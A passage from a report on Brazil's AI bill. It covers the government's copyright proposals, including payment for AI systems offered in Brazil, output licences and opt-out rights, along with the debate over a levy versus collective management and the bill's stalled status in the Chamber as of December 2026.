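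The third proposal would require developers to pay if they offered their systems in Brazil, even if they had trained them abroad. This would answer much of Sérgio Branco's objection that developers would train elsewhere. But a developer could still decide that Brazil was not worth the cost and withdraw its system. Someone would also have to find out which Brazilian works a foreign company had used.

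The fourth would require a licence for commercial use of a system's output. Souza wanted to cover AI that draws on recent journalism to answer a question, as well as AI trained on journalism. He cited a study for the European Parliament on AI summaries in Google's search results. According to his slides, the share of news searches that ended without a click rose from 56% in May 2024 to almost 69% a year later. Visits from search engines to news sites fell from over 2.3 billion to under 1.7 billion.

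The last two proposals would require online services to give owners a technical means of opting out and bar platforms and AI companies from retaliating against owners who do. Souza told the council that some European publishers had opted out of AI use and then disappeared from search rankings. He added that every news outlet Cade had heard from in its inquiry into Google reported falling traffic and said it could not opt out.

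In the transcript of the Conselho de Comunicação Social hearing, Souza also said that the government had been only one of the participants in the Senate debate, and that some things it wanted to keep had dropped out of the text. He hoped the Chamber would pass the bill with the government's changes. He reported that the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* and OpenAI had settled their lawsuit, and took the settlement as an admission of guilt. That inference is too strong, because companies also settle to avoid costs and uncertainty. But the settlement, together with a licence that OpenAI agreed with *O Estado de S. Paulo*, supports his concern that without a law, only large publishers could get paid.

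Marina Pita of Secom spoke next and said that Souza had already presented the government's position in full. Her statement means that the six proposals represented the government's position, at least on copyright, and not just one ministry's. She then discussed a federal levy, known as a CIDE, as an alternative to the Senate's payment model.

Luca Schirru, a copyright specialist at the research institute Ibict, had proposed such a levy earlier in the hearing. It would charge large generative AI companies to fund public AI infrastructure, cultural projects and a basic income for creators. He argued that licences mostly benefit large media groups and that copyright cannot reach contributors such as Wikipedia's editors. He also pointed out that some developers train new systems on the output of older ones, which makes it hard to trace any human author. The bill's copyright section lacks the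 lighter rules that other parts of the bill give small companies and open models, and Schirru thought it should have them.

Pita replied that a levy could not replace payment to owners. Copyright is a private right, so owners could still sue a company that had paid the levy. Schirru had not proposed a replacement, and Pita accepted that the two could coexist, perhaps with a levy on digital advertising. Her objection applies better to the companies she said wanted a levy to solve the payment problem. She offered them collective management instead, which would give them one place to pay. The parties would negotiate the price, the competition authority would watch for abuse, and each association would divide the money among its members.

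She also rejected the claim that payment was impossible to organise, pointing out that the advertising industry can target and sell an advert in milliseconds. The comparison is imperfect, because it is harder to measure what one article contributed to a trained system than whether someone has seen an advert. Collective management avoids part of this problem, because associations can share money by agreed rules without tracing every use.

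### The position in December 2026

On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). The elections ended that month, but on 5 November *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) still described it as a bill before the Chamber. As of early December there is no sign that Ribeiro has presented his report, that a draft has leaked or that the Chamber has scheduled a vote.

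The government's digital markets bill, PL 4675/2025, would give Cade more power over large technology platforms. It got further and reached the Chamber's voting agenda, but Motta postponed the vote on 17 November (Bahia Notícias, *Motta adiou a votação de projeto do governo que prevê a regulação*). The Chamber delayed the vote again on 24 November, and the bill's rapporteur expected it to take place the following week (Altoé, 2026, *Câmara adia novamente votação do projeto de lei de mercados digitais*). As of 1 December, the Chamber had still not recorded a vote (Mann, 2026, *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote*).

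Mann also reported growing U.S. trade pressure, but over the digital markets bill. The AI bill's copyright rules would also require American companies to pay, so similar pressure is plausible, but there is no clear evidence that it caused the delay, and the reasons Motta gave in June were all domestic.

The current legislature ends on 31 January 2027, and Congress normally begins its summer recess on 22 December. The Chamber archives many unfinished bills when a legislature ends, but its internal rules exempt those that came from the Senate or the President. Both AI bills should therefore survive, but the special committee, like other temporary committees, will dissolve with the legislature. The new deputies would have to create another, possibly with a different rapporteur, or take the bill straight to the floor under an urgency procedure.
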